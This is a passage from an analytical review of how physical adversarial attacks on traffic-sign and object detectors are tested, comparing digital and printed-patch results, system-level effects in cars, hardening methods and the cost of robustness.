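REAP compares its benchmark with the simpler test common in earlier work, which puts a drawing of a sign on a random background. Both tests counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the sign or mislabelled it. Against Faster R-CNN, patches ten inches square succeeded on 73.1% of signs in the simple test but only 39.2% in REAP. Against another detector, YOLOF, the figures were 88.6% and 38.9%. The simple test also failed to predict which sign shapes were easier to attack.

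Lighting accounted for much of the difference. Without the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate in REAP rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Correcting for the camera's angle mattered less.

REAP is still a digital test. Hingun and colleagues checked their rendering against 44 pairs of real photographs, but they compared the patch's position and colours, not the detectors' errors. They show that a simple simulation gives different results from a more careful one. The careful one is probably closer to a physical test, but confirming this would require tests with printed patches.

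### Angle

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, did make that comparison. They photographed a scene from many positions, built a three-dimensional computer model of it and attached a patch to the surface of one object in the model. Then they printed the same patch, stuck it on the real object and photographed it. For every photograph they rendered the model from the same camera position. They also tried the usual shortcut of warping the flat patch to suit the view and pasting it into the image. They did all this in seven scenes, with objects such as a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and tested one classifier, the one the patches were designed on. The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier reported the attacker's chosen label:

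| Distance | Angle from head-on | Printed | Pasted | 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
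| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

At close range and a steep angle, pasting predicted success in about 60% of images, but the printed patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute this gap to pasting, which preserves a front-facing look that a real patch loses when seen from the side. That can't fully explain the gap, because between one and three metres the printed patch worked best at steep angles. The rows may contain different mixtures of objects.

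Averaged over all images, pasting was wrong by only 6 percentage points, because its overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. The average alone would not have revealed the error of 60 points. The 3D model's average was almost exactly right, but beyond three metres the model overestimated the attack by 15 to 17 points, and simple pasting was more accurate. This is a serious limitation for road signs, which drivers and their cars mostly see from more than three metres away.

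Yuan and Zhang also used the 3D models to test which parts of expectation over transformation matter. Patches made without it worked almost only near the view they were computed for. Simulating changes of angle, rotation and size during the optimisation gave most of the benefit, while simulating only blur, noise and image compression gave almost none. Hingun and colleagues similarly found that adding random noise or colour changes to the optimisation made no real difference to the attack. An attacker therefore has no easy way to prepare for changes in lighting, which can weaken a patch a great deal.

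Yuan and Zhang also varied a penalty that attackers use to keep a patch's colours printable, and found that it hardly mattered. But they ran this comparison inside the 3D models, with patches that hadn't been printed, so it couldn't have shown the penalty's intended benefit.

### Reports of good transfer

The printed patches in the AdvScene experiment worked in 45% of images, a far higher rate than in APRICOT or the desert. The conditions were easier, since most of the tests were at short range and against the classifier the patches were designed on.

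Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised patches against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together so that they would also work on other detectors. This had some success on image files. The average precision of a third detector, SSD, was 32.1% with their patch and 56.9% with a plain grey one. They write that the printed patches also consistently achieve high success rates, but their evidence is a set of example photographs. They report no success rate or number of trials for the printed patches, so readers can't tell whether these do better than the ones in APRICOT.

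On image files, the patches made by Bagley and colleagues transferred well to some unfamiliar detectors, but the results of the physical test were "not good enough to be reported". Other teams may have had similar failures and left them out, which would make printed attacks look more reliable in the published results than they are. The attacks in the study of commercial cars also had to work on a physical sign and against an unfamiliar model at the same time.

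### When the printed patch does better

Braunegg and colleagues describe their digital results as an upper limit on how well the patches can do in the real world, but in their own data one pairing of patch and detector did better in the physical test. Patches designed on SSD made Faster R-CNN report the intended object in 8% of 300 pasted images and in 14% of 331 photographs. Of the nine pairings in the study, this one ranked sixth in the digital test and second in the physical test.

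In Yuan and Zhang's experiment, the printed patch beat the pasted one in six of the eight combinations of distance and angle. The pasted patch has the higher average only because it did much better in two of the three close-range combinations.

Two studies are too few to show how common such cases are. These cases are also hard to find, because researchers tend to print the attacks that did well on image files. An attack that does poorly on image files but would work in print may never be printed.

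A defence could also work on image files and then fail against printed patches, but none of the studies here documents a clear case. One of Braunegg and colleagues' defences, a patch detector trained only on images with pasted patches, carried over well, with an average precision of 0.94 on photographs of printed ones. But it may not have learned much about attacks, because a version trained on squares of random noise scored almost the same. Both could probably be fooled by a patch in duller colours.

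In REAP, a defence looked less effective in the simple test than in the realistic one. The defence was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. It cut the success rate of small patches against YOLOF from 88.6% to 73.4% in the simple test, and from 38.9% to 12.7% in the realistic one. A developer with only the simple test might have decided that the defence wasn't worth using. Hingun and colleagues rendered their patches rather than printing them, so it is unknown whether the defence works against printed patches.

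### What a failed attack shows

Hartnett and colleagues concluded from their desert experiment that adversarial attacks don't seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical AI systems. But they tried only one attack method and used expectation over transformation for only one patch. For that patch, they simulated scaling from half to double its size, although printing alone had shrunk it by a factor of about 40. They acknowledge that "it is difficult to prove a negative" and that other attacks might succeed. While their experiment is good evidence that these patches fail from 400 feet, it is very weak evidence that the detectors are robust.

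The reason is the one that makes a measured robust accuracy only an upper bound: the tester may have missed a stronger attack. If $A$ is again the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and $A'$ the ones that the tester tried, then in the same conditions

$$\max_{a\in A'} P(\text{error}\mid a) \;\le\; \max_{a\in A} P(\text{error}\mid a).$$

The test estimates only the left side. One successful attack proves that the model can fail in those conditions. A failed attack gives no information about the right side unless there is reason to think the attack was close to the best one available.

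Hingun and colleagues looked for stronger attacks. Against their adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, one patch for each shape of sign succeeded on 5.1% of signs, which seemed surprisingly low. When they computed a separate patch for each individual sign, the rate rose to 16.0%. They treat 16.0% as an upper bound for every threat model, but a better way of computing the patches could exceed it. Their overall conclusion is more cautious, stating that the defended models appear robust but that more research is needed before anyone can be fully confident of this.

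Biton and colleagues first failed to hide a physical cup from Faster R-CNN, then succeeded with a different method. Using another published attack, they lowered the detector's confidence in the cup from 1.0 to 0.4 with a patch pasted into the image, but the printed patch left it at 1.0. They then projected a pattern onto the cup, photographed it, and had a program use the photograph to improve the pattern, repeating the process many times. This let the program account for colour errors and sensor noise, and the detector no longer detected the cup. To use this method in the street, an attacker needs a projector with an unobstructed path to an object that stays still. The method works better on light surfaces, and a threat model that allows only stickers excludes it.

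## From an error in one model to a failure of the whole vehicle

A car can miss a stop sign in half of its camera frames and still stop in time, because detecting the sign in a few frames may be enough. The probability that an error leads to harm, the last factor in the formula for $P(\text{harm})$, therefore depends on everything that comes after the detector. For years, most research on attacks left out this part of the car. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", 2022), a review of 53 papers on attacks against the AI in self-driving cars, calls the lack of system-level testing the most critical gap in the field's methods. The reviewers also simulated attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that model-level and system-level results often contradicted each other. Practice has changed slowly, and *AD²* (2026) still describes closed-loop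 evaluation as rare in research on attacks against driving systems.

### Missed frames and missed stops

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five attacks meant to hide a stop sign from a detector. The attacks came from three published methods: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, tried on one detector, and SIB and FTE, each tried on two.

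The researchers printed the altered signs at full size, stood them at the roadside and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They ran the detectors on the video to measure the share of frames in which each attack worked at each distance. Then, in a simulator, they gave a car correct detections of the stop sign and deleted some at random, at the rates they had measured on the road. The rest of the car's software included a standard tracker and a planner from Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu.

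Averaged over all distances, the attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames. The simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph).

The tracker explains part of this. With Apollo's settings, it deletes an object only after the detector has missed it in six frames in a row. If the detector misses the sign in each frame with probability $q$, independently of the other frames, it misses the sign in any given six in a row with probability $q^6$. That is 1.6% when $q$ is 50%, and 74% when $q$ is 95%. The tracker is therefore unlikely to lose the sign unless the attack is very strong.

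The rest of the explanation is that the attacks tended to work best from far away, where the car could miss the sign at first and still stop in time. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the detector YOLOv3 still found the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames, early enough for the car to brake.

The 71.2%, which belongs to the stickers, also has a problem of its own. The table gives the percentage of frames in which YOLOv2 found the sign:

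| Distance | Clean sign found | Sign with stickers found | Counted as attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 100 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| 5 to 10 m | 100 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 | 23.8 |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 | 65.4 |
| 20 to 25 m | 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| 25 to 45 m | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Beyond 20 metres the detector never found the sign, even without stickers, yet all those frames count as successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres it found the sign slightly more often with the stickers than without. The usual formula for the attack success rate leaves out objects that the model misses anyway, and would have given a much lower figure. The drop from 71.2% to zero therefore overstates how much the rest of the car protects against the attack. Testing on real hardware is a good idea, but this result is a poor argument for it, although *Experimental Evaluation of Security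 Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites it, with its success rate of over 70%, as a central reason for such testing.

The zero also depends on the set-up. Wang, Luo and colleagues deleted detections independently, frame by frame. Real misses probably come in clusters, since neighbouring frames look alike, and a cluster of misses can make a tracker lose a sign. Braking also matters, because a car that slows at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2a$ to stop. From 35 mph, this is about 20 metres with hard braking at 6.0 m/s² and 36 metres with gentler braking at 3.4 m/s². When the team varied the tracker and the braking for one attack, FTE against YOLOv5, the car with hard braking still never crossed the line. The car with gentle braking crossed it in 20% of runs under one tracker setting and 50% under another. A car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from further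 away, where the attack hid it in nearly every frame.

The same team also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from a detector. With the pattern unmodified, the car hit the simulated pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. They give no figure for a pedestrian in plain clothes, so the pattern may not have caused all of these collisions. Their conclusion that existing attacks can't achieve any system-level effects is too strong, because their own data support it only for five stop-sign attacks on a car that brakes hard.

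### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks with the whole car in mind. Like most physical attacks, the originals used expectation over transformation. Their designers drew the sign's size in the simulated views uniformly from a range, so large and small signs were equally common. When a car approaches at constant speed, however, the sign looks small for most of the approach.

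Let $L$ be the real width of the sign, $D$ its distance and $F$ the focal length of the camera. The width of the sign in the image is then $s = LF/D$. The car covers a small distance $dD$ in time $dD/v$, and since $D = LF/s$, the number of frames in which the sign has a width between $s$ and $s+ds$ is

$$\frac{\eta L F}{v\,s^2}\,ds,$$

where $\eta$ is the number of frames per second. A sign 50 pixels wide is therefore four times as common as one 100 pixels wide. The team drew sizes in this proportion. They also restricted the range of sizes to the distances that matter, from the furthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign down to the braking distance. Hiding the sign any later achieves nothing, because the car can no longer stop before the line.

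| Attack and detector | Frames hidden, original | Frames hidden, redesigned | Stop-line violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The original attacks caused no violations in any of these six cases, so the redesign raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. (The 10% figure comes from a version with an extra smoothing term.) Each change had a much smaller effect alone, with average violation rates of 20% for the new sizes and 28% for the restricted range.

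The model-level scores rose by only 17 to 21 points. A tester relying on those scores alone would have seen a moderate improvement and missed the change from a car that always stops to one that usually doesn't. The tester would also have ranked the attacks in the wrong order. The redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in fewer frames than the original stickers did on YOLOv2, but it made the car cross the stop line in every run at 35 mph, and the stickers never made it do so. Speed also affects the outcome because a faster car must start braking further from the sign, where these attacks are stronger.

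The table omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, apparently because Wang, Luo and colleagues included only cases in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. Yet they report no violations with clean signs at any of the three speeds in their first experiment, and they don't explain the discrepancy. They acknowledge that they assumed full knowledge of the detector and that the effect on real vehicles remains unclear.

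### Four cars on a parking roof

Several of the same researchers also tested commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues had to rebuild all three hiding methods because nobody had published the code. On research models, their versions did about as well as the originals or better. They computed each pattern on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Of the four cars, one read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one, which they call C2, read both, for a total of five sign-reading functions. With three methods and two substitutes, that makes the 30 combinations.

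The tests were run on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. A person drove each car past the sign three times per combination, at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. The tests covered the complete sign-reading product but not the brakes.

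Every car showed the clean signs in all three runs. Two combinations worked every time, both on C2's stop-sign function: the stickers computed on Faster R-CNN and the SIB pattern computed on YOLOv5. SIB's designers had reported a transfer rate of 46.1%. The other 28 combinations failed every time, including all of those with FTE, although its designers had reported a success against an unnamed commercial car.

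The overall 6.67% counts drives (6 out of 90), unlike the published 51.6%, and depends heavily on the mix of functions tested. Attacks succeeded in 2 of the 12 stop-sign combinations (17%), both among the 6 for C2's stop-sign function (33%), and in none of the 18 speed-limit combinations. Each combination succeeded in all three of its drives or in none, so no car in the test had a 6.67% chance of missing a sign. More drives might have blurred this pattern, because an attack that works half the time still fails three times in a row one time in eight.

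Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that the results generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get this figure, they added up all the sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands. Different models of a brand may well use different cameras and software.

### Signs that the car remembers

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team parked each car, held up a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, and took it away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the four cars, C2 to C4, behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. These cars had stored the sign's type and location, and cleared the entry only when they passed that location. Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, and it lasts far longer than an ordinary tracker's memory.

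A car with such a memory needs to see the sign properly only once. Suppose that it needs $t$ seconds to store a sign. In that time it travels $vt$ metres. If the detector can find a clean sign from a distance $d$, the approach consists of $m = d/(vt)$ segments, and each one gives the car a chance to store the sign. Let $f_j$ be the probability that the attack succeeds in segment $j$, and assume that the segments are independent. An attack that hides a sign must succeed in every segment:

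$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j.$$

An appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that isn't there, fails only if it fails in every segment:

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-f_j).$$

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five segments. Hiding must succeed in all five, which has a probability of $0.5^5$, or 3.1%. Appearing needs to succeed in only one, which has a probability of $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%. A score based on frames would be 50% for both. When the success rates per segment are equal, hiding is never easier than appearing, because succeeding in every segment includes succeeding in at least one.

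Researchers usually measure success in fixed bands of distance, such as 5 to 10 metres. With $n$ bands of equal width, each contains $m/n$ segments, so the formula for hiding becomes

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},$$

with $f_i$ now the rate in band $i$. The formula for appearing changes in the same way. Wang, Xie and colleagues used it to recalculate the three hiding methods, from photographs of printed signs at up to 30 metres. "Own model" is the detector that the attack was designed on, and the transfer figures are averages over six other detectors:

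| Attack | Own model, frames | Own model, SysHA | Transfer, frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The stickers' score falls from 56.8% to 6.6% largely because they hid the sign in only 10% of frames in the 5 to 10 metre band. One low rate sharply reduces a product, whereas in an average, high rates in other bands can offset it. For the same reason, the stickers and FTE can score lower on the detectors they were designed for than on unfamiliar ones.

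The 56.8% has the same flaw as the 71.2%, because the figures for each band are the same as in the 2023 study. Without the two bands in which YOLOv2 found no clean signs, the average would be 35%. The new measure, SysHA, has the advantage that leaving out those bands would hardly change it, because multiplying by 99.9% and 100% makes almost no difference.

The 6.6% figure depends partly on an assumption. The parked-car experiment showed that one second is long enough to store a sign, but did not establish the minimum time needed. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second, and over speeds of 25 to 35 mph. For the stickers at 30 mph, the formula gives 15% if $t$ is one second and 2% if it is half a second.

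Memory can also reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often. SIB includes both a hiding and an appearing attack. The hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the appearing attack when counted in frames on its own model. Under the new formulas, the hiding attack succeeds in 45.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 87.6%. A later refinement for appearing attacks raised another method's success from under 70% of frames to over 80%, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

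### How well memory explains the car tests

Car C1 does not fit this explanation. It was the only one of the four cars without spatial memorisation, so hiding a sign from it should have been easiest, yet all six attacks on it failed. Both successful attacks were on C2, which does have spatial memorisation. The stop-sign results are therefore the opposite of what the explanation predicts, though with only two cars that could be a coincidence.

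Perhaps C1's detector resisted patterns computed on other models. The scoring may also have contributed. If the attack counted as a failure whenever the stop sign appeared briefly on the display during the approach, then a brief detection was enough to defeat it, as it would be in a car with memory, even though C1 has none. The attacks on the other two cars, C3 and C4, may have failed because the cars remembered the sign or because the patterns never fooled their detectors. The detectors' output for each frame would settle the question, but only the manufacturers can see it. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor and ask for more work on root causes.

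The paper notes that the recalculated transfer rate, 12.6% on average, is close to the rate found in the cars. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the 12.6% assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the cars moved at 5 mph. A car takes about 2 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 30 mph, and more than 13 at 5 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign and the attack succeeds in half the segments, the formula gives 21% at the higher speed and about 0.01% at the lower one. By this formula, hiding a sign on the parking roof was very hard, and the same attacks could do better on a road. This makes the two successes on C2 more striking, since an attack must succeed in about 95% of approaches to each segment to have even a 50% chance of getting through 13 of them.

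The formulas also assume that segments are independent, which is doubtful because neighbouring segments share the same sign, light and detector. If all five segments in the earlier example succeeded or failed together, hiding and appearing would both succeed 50% of the time. If the outcomes tend to go together but not perfectly, the true figure lies between 3.1% and 50% for hiding, and between 50% and 96.9% for appearing. Using $f$ is also an approximation, because it is a share of frames, while the formula requires the probability that the car fails to store the sign during a whole segment. At 20 frames a second, a detector that misses the sign in half of the frames still detects it ten times a second.

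Regardless of these details, a car that remembers signs is harder to trick into missing a real sign, and easier to trick into detecting a fake one, than its per-frame score suggests. The exact percentages are much less reliable than the direction of the effect.

### Attacks that did fool production cars

An earlier experiment succeeded much more often. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a maker of car electronics, altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different number. They couldn't inspect the car's network, so they generated about 1,500 candidate signs on their own classifier, showed them on a television and photographed the screen from various angles. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views, chose some of these by hand and printed them at full size. They drove a production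 car past the printed signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled it, and these did so on almost every lap.

This 40% isn't comparable with the 6.67%. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as failed when the car ignored a sign, which is what a hiding attack tries to achieve, and as successful when the system froze for about a minute, a reaction they hadn't expected and couldn't explain. The 40% also covers only signs that had survived two rounds of selection, so the rate for an average candidate could be far lower. Selection is still fair for judging what a determined attacker could do, since an attacker can also discard the signs that don't work.

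It is unclear how remembering earlier readings would affect this kind of attack, and Wang, Xie and colleagues leave the question to future studies. The altered sign has to work from a distance if the car keeps the first number it reads, or just before the car passes it if a later reading replaces an earlier one.

A more recent test on commercial cars fits the formula for appearing attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but like traffic signs to a detector. They drove two cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times per scenario. In 97% of the drives, the car displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h or a warning of children crossing. Two members of the team had also worked on both of the studies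 led by Wang, so this isn't an independent check. It also doesn't replicate the hiding results, since its goal was to make signs appear. The pictures work partly because they resemble signs, and 21% of participants in a survey thought they saw a real one.

Ma and colleagues also counted how often a simulated car stopped for a false stop sign, a test in which success in one segment wasn't enough. The car stopped in all ten runs with their own picture, and never with SIB's appearing attack or two others. They attribute the difference to range. On real photographs, YOLOv3 recognised their picture from 30 metres away but SIB's pattern only from about 15, which gave the car too little time to react. The formula for appearing attacks counts a success in any segment, however late. That suits a speed limit, which the car only has to display as it passes. For an unwanted stop, the formula should count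 only the segments in which the car can still react.

Another simulation also showed that false detections can leave a car's driving unchanged. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a picture of a red flower on pedestrians' T-shirts, with a hidden pattern meant to make a car see a stop sign. The driving model they attacked describes in words what it sees, so they could count its mentions of stop signs. With one standing pedestrian, the count rose from about 10 per run with a plain shirt to 18, but the car didn't stop in any of ten runs. With two standing pedestrians who each wore half of the picture, the count was 26, and again the car never stopped. When the two walked alongside the car, the count was slightly lower, at 22, but the car stopped in five of ten runs.

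Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues have good evidence for their conclusion that an attack must persist over time to affect the car. Across all the versions with two pedestrians, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs when they walked and in none of 70 when they stood still. The evidence that the hidden pattern matters is much weaker. With walking pedestrians, the plain flower stopped the car in three runs out of ten and plain shirts in one, and with so few runs, even a difference between one and five could be chance. The pattern had looked essential on the detector used to design the attack, where it succeeded in 33% of images and the flower alone in less than 1%.

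## Conditions and attackers that the test leaves out

The studies of altered signs did not measure exposure, $P(c)$, which is how often each condition occurs in use. If a tester never tries a condition, the error rate under that condition is missing from the sum for $P(\text{harm})$, and anyone who relies on the score in effect treats that rate as zero. A system that does well against the tested threat can therefore still do badly against the threat it meets in use.

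### Hardening against the wrong attack

In 2019 the usual way to harden an image classifier was adversarial training against faint changes spread over the whole image. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether this also protects against attacks that somebody could carry out with real objects. One of their classifiers read 16 kinds of US traffic sign, and the other recognised ten celebrities. They hardened both against changes of up to 16 (out of 255) per pixel. Then they added the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues to stop signs, and patches to the faces, all on image files. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got right:

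| Images and attack | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, no attack | 98.69 | 96.95 |
| Signs, pixels changed by up to 8 | 24.65 | 86.76 |
| Stop signs with stickers | 25 | 42.5 |
| Faces, pixels changed by up to 8 | 0 | 73.62 |
| Faces, patch over 5% of the image | 80.69 | 48.26 |
| Faces, patch over 20% of the image | 9.76 | 23.54 |

The hardened sign classifier did very well on the attack it was trained for, but it still misread more than half of the stop signs with stickers. The test included only 40 of these signs, so the improvement in accuracy from 25% to 42.5% comes from seven signs.

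The result for small patches on faces is worse, because hardening made the classifier easier to fool. A developer who used the pixel test to choose between the two face classifiers would have picked the one more vulnerable to these patches.

Wu and colleagues also tried eyeglass frames with a computed pattern. Against strong versions of this attack, no classifier with adversarial training recognised more than 40% of the faces. Another hardening method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. It did better than adversarial training against the stickers, classifying 62.5% of stop signs correctly, but recognised fewer than 20% of the faces with glasses.

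The two kinds of attack come from different sets. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$, then

$$A_{\text{pixel}} = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}, \qquad A_{\text{patch}} = \{\delta : \delta_i = 0 \text{ outside the patch}\}.$$

A black sticker on a white letter changes some pixels by up to 255, far more than the pixel attacker is allowed to, but only the pixel attacker can alter the whole image. Neither attacker's set of possible changes contains the other's, so a low worst-case error rate against one puts no limit on the error rate against the other.

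Wu and colleagues then trained the sign classifier on images with a different attack, a rectangle placed where it most disrupted the classifier's answer and filled with a computed pattern. The classifier correctly classified 90.5% of the stop signs with stickers, although the stickers are several small shapes rather than one rectangle. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 98.69% to 92.51%.

The new protection weakened against patches much larger than the rectangles used in training, which covered about 10% of the image. Patches covering 15% hardly affected the face classifier, but with patches covering 25% it recognised only 24% or 44% of the faces, depending on the shape of the training rectangle.

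Wu and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on robustness to real stickers, because a real sticker must also work after printing and from different viewpoints. Like any measured robustness, this bound depends on how strong the simulated attacks were.

Other researchers adopted the rectangle as a test. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) applies it to two collections of small images and claims that its defence has great potential against physically realisable attacks. The paper bases this claim on rectangles in image files. Hingun and colleagues' results for detectors give better support for training on patches, although they also come from rendered patches, not printed ones.

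### Attacks that need no optimisation

An attacker may not need a computed pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested driver-assistance systems with plain pictures of objects. When a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard, a Tesla on autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. A projected image of a pedestrian made the car brake. Another commercial system, the Mobileye 630, gave false notifications about projected road signs. They say the method requires no special expertise and no knowledge of the model.

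Most robustness tests couldn't have revealed this weakness, because the picture did show a stop sign and they would have scored the detector's answer as correct. The mistake was to treat a picture as an object, and training on labelled photographs doesn't require a detector to distinguish the two. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had also chosen, as a precaution, to make the car react to what the camera detected even when its radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing there.

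One defence combines four small networks that judge an object's light, context, surface and depth. It reached a true positive rate of 0.994 with no false positives, but the test used the kind of attack its designers had in mind, so the caution about hardened classifiers applies here too.

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco used an even simpler method. They put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, and the cars stayed where they were until somebody removed the cone. The cars' perception may have made no error, since stopping is a sensible response to an unexplained object on the bonnet. If so, the formula for $P(\text{harm})$ would not count the harm this attack caused, which was an immobile car in the street. A tester who assumed that attackers want to hide objects from a car would also miss this attack, because the protesters wanted the car to stop.

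### Attacks that nobody mounts

Laboratories can also make the opposite mistake of studying attacks that nobody uses. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), from universities and companies such as Meta and Norton, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this is common. They examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% concerned computer vision. Only three papers gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

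Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, but found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples. A security company gave them data from its detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector had been uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. The researchers found that the vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

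Human expertise can be enough to beat a phishing detector. In a 2021 contest to evade one with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

An important weakness of the phishing data as evidence about attackers is that they cover only pages on which the detector was uncertain. If an attacker had computed a page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, it would not have been among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their title's claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)". In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited them for the lack of any concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients, but that citation repeats the earlier claim and does not add a new search for cases.

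A model can be open to attack even if no real attacker computes a gradient. Gmail uses an openly published model, Magika, to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable malware detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes altered files that fool Magika, so that Gmail's service sends malware to the wrong detector. The researchers used gradients in this demonstration, but they point out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best.

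### When robustness is worth its price

Even if an attack is possible, protection against it may cost more than it saves. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, made this case in 2025 with a simple model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacked inputs no more often than on others. The two models then cost the same when

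$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = (1-A+z)\big[c_n(1-p) + c_a p\big].$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{c_a\, p\, A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\, p}.$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this is $pA$. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, robustness is worth less than one percentage point of accuracy. That excludes the cost of training for robustness, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to over 1,000 times that of ordinary training. They conclude that most companies should rely on other measures, such as limiting who can use the model or auditing a random sample of its predictions.

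The conclusion depends heavily on an error caused by an attack costing about as much as an ordinary one. If it costs 100 times as much, the same formula justifies giving up 48 points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan out of the country.

The sign classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on rectangles gives a more concrete example. It lost 6.2 points on ordinary signs and gained 65.5 points on stop signs with stickers. With equal costs, the training pays off only if more than 8.6% of signs carry stickers, which is absurdly high for a street. If a misread sign with stickers is 100 times as costly, one sign in about a thousand is enough. (This is a rough calculation, because the loss is an average over all kinds of sign. On stop signs without stickers, the classifier lost nothing.)

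Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. Robustness also matters when customers hold a copy of the product and can take it apart, as researchers did with an antivirus program. Anyone who can afford a car, for example, can study it at leisure, although extracting the network from it may be difficult.

One case shows that criminals do attack machine perception when there is enough money in it. Fraudsters in China got past a government facial recognition system using stolen photographs and deepfakes, without needing an adversarial patch, and obtained $77 million through false invoices.

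### What the lack of reported attacks proves

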